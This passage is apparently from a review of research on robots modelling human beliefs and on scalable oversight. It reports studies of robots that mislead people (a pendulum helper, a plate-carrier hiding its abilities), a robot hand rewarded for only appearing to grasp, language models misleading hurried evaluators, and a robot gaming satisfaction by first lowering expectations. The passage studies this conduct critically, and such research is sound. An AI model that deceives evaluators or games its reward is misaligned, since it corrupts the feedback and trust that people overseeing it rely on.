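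Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a virtual pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped. The other also aimed to keep the person involved, and started by tipping the pendulum the wrong way. With the second robot, people were active more of the time (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001), but the pendulum was upright less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the first robot and 3.45 for the second, although keeping it upright was a goal of both. They reported understanding the two robots about equally well.

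The ratings are good evidence that the robot misled people without their realising it. The extra activity is weaker evidence, because a pendulum that someone keeps tipping over takes more work to balance, whatever the person balancing it believes about the robot's motives. Losey and Sadigh suggest using such robots in rehabilitation, where patients who get too much help do too little themselves.

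### Feedback on something that did not happen

False beliefs also distort what a robot learns from feedback, even when the robot is not trying to mislead anyone. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and the viewers approved. A system that takes this approval literally learns to put its hand in front of the ball. If the system accounted for the viewers' belief that they had seen a grasp, it could credit the approval to grasping.

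The person's belief here is about what happened, so a model of it is first-order by Brooks and Szafir's definition. But it enters the inference in the same way as a belief about what the robot knows. Let f(x) be the true features of a behaviour x, and e(x) the features the person believes it has. The behaviour is worth θ·f(x) to her, but she rates it at θ·e(x). Given e, a system can infer θ from her ratings and then use f to choose what to do.

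This works only if her ratings reveal enough. Adding a vector v to the weights leaves every rating unchanged if v·e(x) = 0 for everything she rated, so the system can't tell θ from θ + v. That is harmless if v·f(x) = 0 for everything the system could ever do. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete if this holds for every such v. When θ could be any set of weights, completeness means that for every possible behaviour x there are numbers cᵢ such that

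f(x) = Σ cᵢ e(xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the behaviours she rated. The true features of anything the system might do have to be a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who reviews computer code and misses a security flaw. In a simplified version, she gives a weight of 2 to code that works and −5 to a flaw:

| Program | True features (works, flawed) | Features she sees | Her rating |
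|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −3 |

Suppose the system has only her ratings of A and B. If it takes them literally, it infers that flaws don't matter, since the flawed program scored as well as the sound one. If it accounts for what she saw, it infers that working code is worth 2 and that it has no evidence about flaws. Once she has noticed the flaw in C and rated it, the system that accounts for what she saw can calculate the correct weight of −5, even though she still hasn't noticed the flaw in B. The literal system now has two different ratings for the same true features, and its best fit gives flaws a weight of only −2.5.

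Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for missing ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a system learns what a child likes in a story from her reactions to four stories. Three stories are enough if it is known in advance that her weight on scariness is exactly the opposite of her weight on moral lessons.

These results assume that the person gives exact numerical ratings and that the system knows e, which a designer will rarely know. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the true one if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. But a richer model can leave more ambiguity, so it may need more varied examples.

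### Language models as ready-made models of a person

Lang and Forré suggest building this richer model from a large AI model trained on broad data. Its internal representation of a behaviour would replace f. For e, designers could prompt the same model to imitate a typical human evaluator's thinking, or use an earlier version from its training, which might have blind spots similar to a person's. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. Prompting may change what the model writes without changing the internal representations the method relies on.

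Brooks and Szafir listed four possible beliefs by hand, but a robot in a kitchen would need many more. *AutoToM* (2025) instead uses a language model to propose which mental variables matter, such as a goal or a belief, what values they could take, and which moments are relevant. It then applies Bayesian inference to what the person did, and revises the proposed model if the result is too uncertain.

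Testing whether a language model can track second-order beliefs by itself is harder than it looks, because a model can answer some questions correctly without tracking them. Suppose a person puts a cup in a cupboard while a robot watches, then moves it to a shelf after the robot has left. She thinks the robot thinks the cup is in the cupboard. To work this out, a model has to distinguish the move, which determined her own belief, from the earlier placement, which determined what she thinks the robot believes. If the robot had also watched the move, that event would have determined both, and a model could give the right answer just by reporting where the cup is.

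*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier tests consist largely of questions with this shortcut. In three of them, only 40, 36 and 7 per cent of the second-order questions depended on two separate events. The paper introduces new questions that always do. Four leading language models averaged 73.5 per cent accuracy on the first-order questions and 44.6 per cent on the second-order ones. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 92 and 62 per cent. People also found the new questions hard, though they answered from memory.

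You and colleagues also built a system in which a language model reads a story once and records who saw each event and who knew that those people had seen it. An ordinary program then looks up the answers. With GPT-6 Sol, the system scored 70 per cent on second-order questions about written narratives, compared with 58 per cent when the model reasoned step by step. An earlier method called TimeToM scored 83 per cent on the same questions. The new system's main advantage is with beliefs nested four or five deep, which the robots described here don't need.

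A robot whose teachers take turns would therefore do better to keep its own log of who was present for each lesson than to ask a language model what each teacher thinks the robot knows. Even a language model that correctly answers direct questions about beliefs may not act accordingly. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found this problem, though newer models may do better.

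### Whether a robot should model its own influence

Any robot affects what people think of it, even by standing still. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot should estimate a person's trust, expectations and comfort, predict how its actions will change them, and aim for the person's satisfaction as well as progress on the task. For example, it might slow down to win back the trust of someone it has startled. They acknowledge that a robot able to influence someone for the better can use the same means for the worse, a problem they call influential inseparability. But they argue that leaving this influence out of the robot's model is more dangerous, because designers can only limit an influence that the model represents.

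The robot hand supports Lang and Forré's argument. The system had no model of its evaluators, yet their feedback rewarded it for fooling them. Lang and Forré also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise to check the models' work. A system can learn to exploit a person's beliefs even if it doesn't model them.

The plate-carrying robot supports the opposite worry, that a model of the person's beliefs lets a robot manipulate her. Without such a model, the robot carried all four plates. It began to hide its abilities only when it could predict what she would conclude from seeing it carry one plate, though nobody had programmed it to deceive.

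The robot benefited from deceiving the person because its reward differed from hers. If it had maximised the sum of the two rewards, carrying all four plates would have given a total of 6.4, and misleading her only 4.8. A shared reward, as in the cooperative games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, therefore removes the motive to deceive in this example. But even with a shared reward, a robot that is wrong about what the person wants may steer her towards the wrong goal and take her growing agreement as confirmation.

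The danger also depends on what the robot is trying to change. When Tian and colleagues' robot taught people about the arm's drift, anyone could have checked what they learned by measuring the drift. There is no similar way to check whether a robot is right to change someone's goal. In the tray simulation, the researchers assumed that the robot knew which goal was best.

Rewarding a robot for satisfying people is risky for the same reason. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that a robot might sometimes please people by exceeding their low expectations. A robot rewarded for satisfaction could then earn more by lowering those expectations first.

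Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a robot may change a person's trust and penalising it for reducing her autonomy, but they have not built or tested either safeguard. Limiting how fast trust changes could also conflict with honesty, since a robot whose brakes have just failed ought to lower her trust at once. In their only experiment, which was preliminary, students were told to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions could largely tell which the students had been told to do (a correlation of 0.69). This shows that a robot's behaviour affects people's opinion of it, but not that a robot can plan such effects or keep them within limits.

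Both safeguards also need a model with separate, labelled estimates of things like trust. Losey describes later robots from his group that compress a person's past behaviour into a few learned numbers and plan how to change that person's strategy. Those numbers have no fixed meaning, so a designer who wanted to limit changes in trust would first have to find out whether any of them represents trust.
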